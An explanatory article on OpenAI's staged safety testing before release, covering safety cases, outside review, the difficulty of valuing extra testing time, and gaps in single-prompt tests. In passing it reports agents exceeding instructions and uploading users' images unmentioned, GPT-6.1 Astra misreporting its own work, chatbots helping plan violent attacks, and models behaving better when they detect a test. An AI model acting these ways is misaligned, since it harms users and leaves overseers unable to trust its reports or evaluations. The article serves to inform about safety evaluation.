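Isolation matters most at the beginning, when OpenAI knows least about how the model behaves. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, staff at the second stage can give the model access to more of the internet, the company's messages and its code. Wider access makes mistakes more dangerous, but it also lets OpenAI watch the model do long, real tasks before the public can use it. Staff are still not typical users, so they might notice an agent exceeding its instructions but miss a chatbot giving bad advice to somebody in a personal crisis.

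A review of this kind sets a condition for release instead of a number of weeks, so in principle it could clear a safe model quickly and might never clear an unsafe one. OpenAI acknowledges that the requirements slow its releases. It also wants to make a "safety case" for each model, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those for aircraft and nuclear plants. But in September it still called such cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

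The value of the reviews depends on the standard for passing them, which OpenAI largely sets itself. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's decisions, and OpenAI has invited outside groups to examine its work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of these groups, Transluce, will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after post-training. The article also reports a lawsuit in which California accuses OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

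### Why nobody can put a value on a month of testing

We can't tell from the releases described here how much safer a chatbot becomes with each extra month of work. Even the reported periods cover different things.

| Model | Reported time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | Safety research, risk assessment and changes to the model |
| o3 (2025) | Days | Testers' evaluations |
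| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Several weeks | Delays to parts of development and release |

The models also differed greatly in what they could do. GPT-4 mostly answered questions, while GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them without help. OpenAI changed its policies too, for example by introducing safe completions. The tests became harder, and some of the newest measure problems that nobody was testing for in 2023. If a model from 2026 has more recorded failures than one from 2023, this may only mean that OpenAI looked for more kinds of failure.

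Comparing models is also difficult because companies spend the most time on the ones that worry them most. Hospital patients who receive the most treatment are often the sickest, so a naive comparison would make the treatment look harmful. Similarly, OpenAI delayed Astra because it was unusually dangerous. If Astra caused more harm than a weaker model that was tested for a week, that would not show the delay was useless.

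In a fair experiment, researchers would give several copies of the same model different amounts of testing and repair, then have new testers attack all of them without knowing which was which. The two experiments on safety data come close, but they varied the number of examples, not the time. Meta followed one model, Llama 2-Chat, through several rounds and saw the discovery rate fall, but it changed the training between rounds and the testers gained experience, so this doesn't isolate the effect of time either.

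OpenAI used extra time to secure Astra's training and repair its safeguards, and testing found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before the public did. But a company can also spend time on tests that don't measure the problem, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

### What tests of single prompts miss

Many safety tests send one prompt, grade the reply and start again. This takes little effort and makes models easy to compare, but people reveal what they want over a conversation. In late 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots with this in mind. Their researchers used accounts for supposed 13-year-old boys to test 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of the ten were willing to help. Claude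 and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably tried to discourage the user.

According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, the researchers asked DeepSeek's chatbot about long-range rifles, and it ended its answer with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" Many hunters could ask the same question, and a test that sent only that question would probably count a helpful answer as correct. The answer was dangerous because the researchers were posing as people interested in violence. A chatbot has to consider the question together with what the user has already revealed, and a test has to include that information.

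Gizmodo considers the findings alarming but limited in scope and statistical rigour. Eighteen scenarios are too few to rank ten chatbots precisely, and the companies have released new models since then. The researchers also tested finished products, so a failure could have come from the model's training, a missing filter or both. Still, the test shows that popular chatbots could fail without a jailbreak.

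AI agents create a further problem because their actions may be harmful even when their text isn't. Grok 4.20's refusals in chat, for example, did not carry over to harmful tasks with software tools. An agent can also do harm while carrying out an innocent task. Engadget reports that OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which its agents had posted users' images to photo-sharing websites. A tester who graded only the agent's final message would miss any upload it didn't mention, so a tester needs a record of every action. GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports about its own work make such records even more important.

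Some misuse only becomes clear across several conversations. To catch it, OpenAI has extended Astra's monitoring to take in more context for accounts it considers high-risk. A realistic test of this safeguard would have to spread a harmful project over days, as a patient attacker might, so automation may not shorten this kind of testing much.

Even a long and realistic test can mislead if the model detects the test and behaves better than usual. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend that developers track how often this happens and set limits beyond which work on the model can't proceed, according to The Indian Express.
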